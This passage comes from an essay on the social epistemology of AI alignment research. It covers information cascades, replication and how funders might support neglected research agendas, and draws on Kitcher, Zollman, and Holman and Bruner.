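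Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science, along with individual ambition, influence how a community divides its work. In alignment, those institutions include companies that want products as well as knowledge.

The models also mostly treat approaches as separate, but in practice work on one can contribute to another. SAE researchers built better linear probes to test SAEs, and OpenAI's models for critiquing computer code came partly out of research on debate. Zollman's less connected communities also take longer to reach a consensus, which is a serious drawback if a safety method has to be ready before a particular model is.

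### Remedies

Publishing reasons has the strongest support from the cascade models. Even a few public tests can correct a crowd that has gone wrong, so a lab that drops an agenda could help a lot by publishing a short account of what it tried, what failed and whether other priorities played a part. Even a note saying only that a team closed because its leader resigned would be useful, because outsiders would know not to treat the closure as evidence against the method. But such notes don't help a student who already doubts the popular approach and is afraid to say so.

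Replication helps most when it is done independently. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient seeking a second medical opinion might withhold the first one from the second doctor. A research group could similarly choose its tests and write down what would change its mind before looking at the lab's results. It should also use different tools where possible, since a repeat with the same SAEs could reproduce the same flaw. Because credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, funders would probably have to pay for replication deliberately.

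Kitcher's argument from diminishing returns supports funding minority approaches, but small grants to isolated individuals may be wasted if a method needs a team. Supporting four people on one neglected approach for several years would often be better than supporting one person on each of four approaches. Funders also need to differ from one another, because if they all ask the same lab which approaches are promising, or all reward the same measure of success, their grants will reproduce the selection effect that Holman and Bruner describe.

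No funder can support every unpopular idea, and some deserve to be dropped. A rough test, based on Kitcher's formula, is to compare how much one more researcher would add to the neglected approach with how much the popular one would lose without her. Nobody can calculate these amounts for a real alignment agenda, but a funder can ask applicants what they would do that nobody else is doing, and what result would make them stop.
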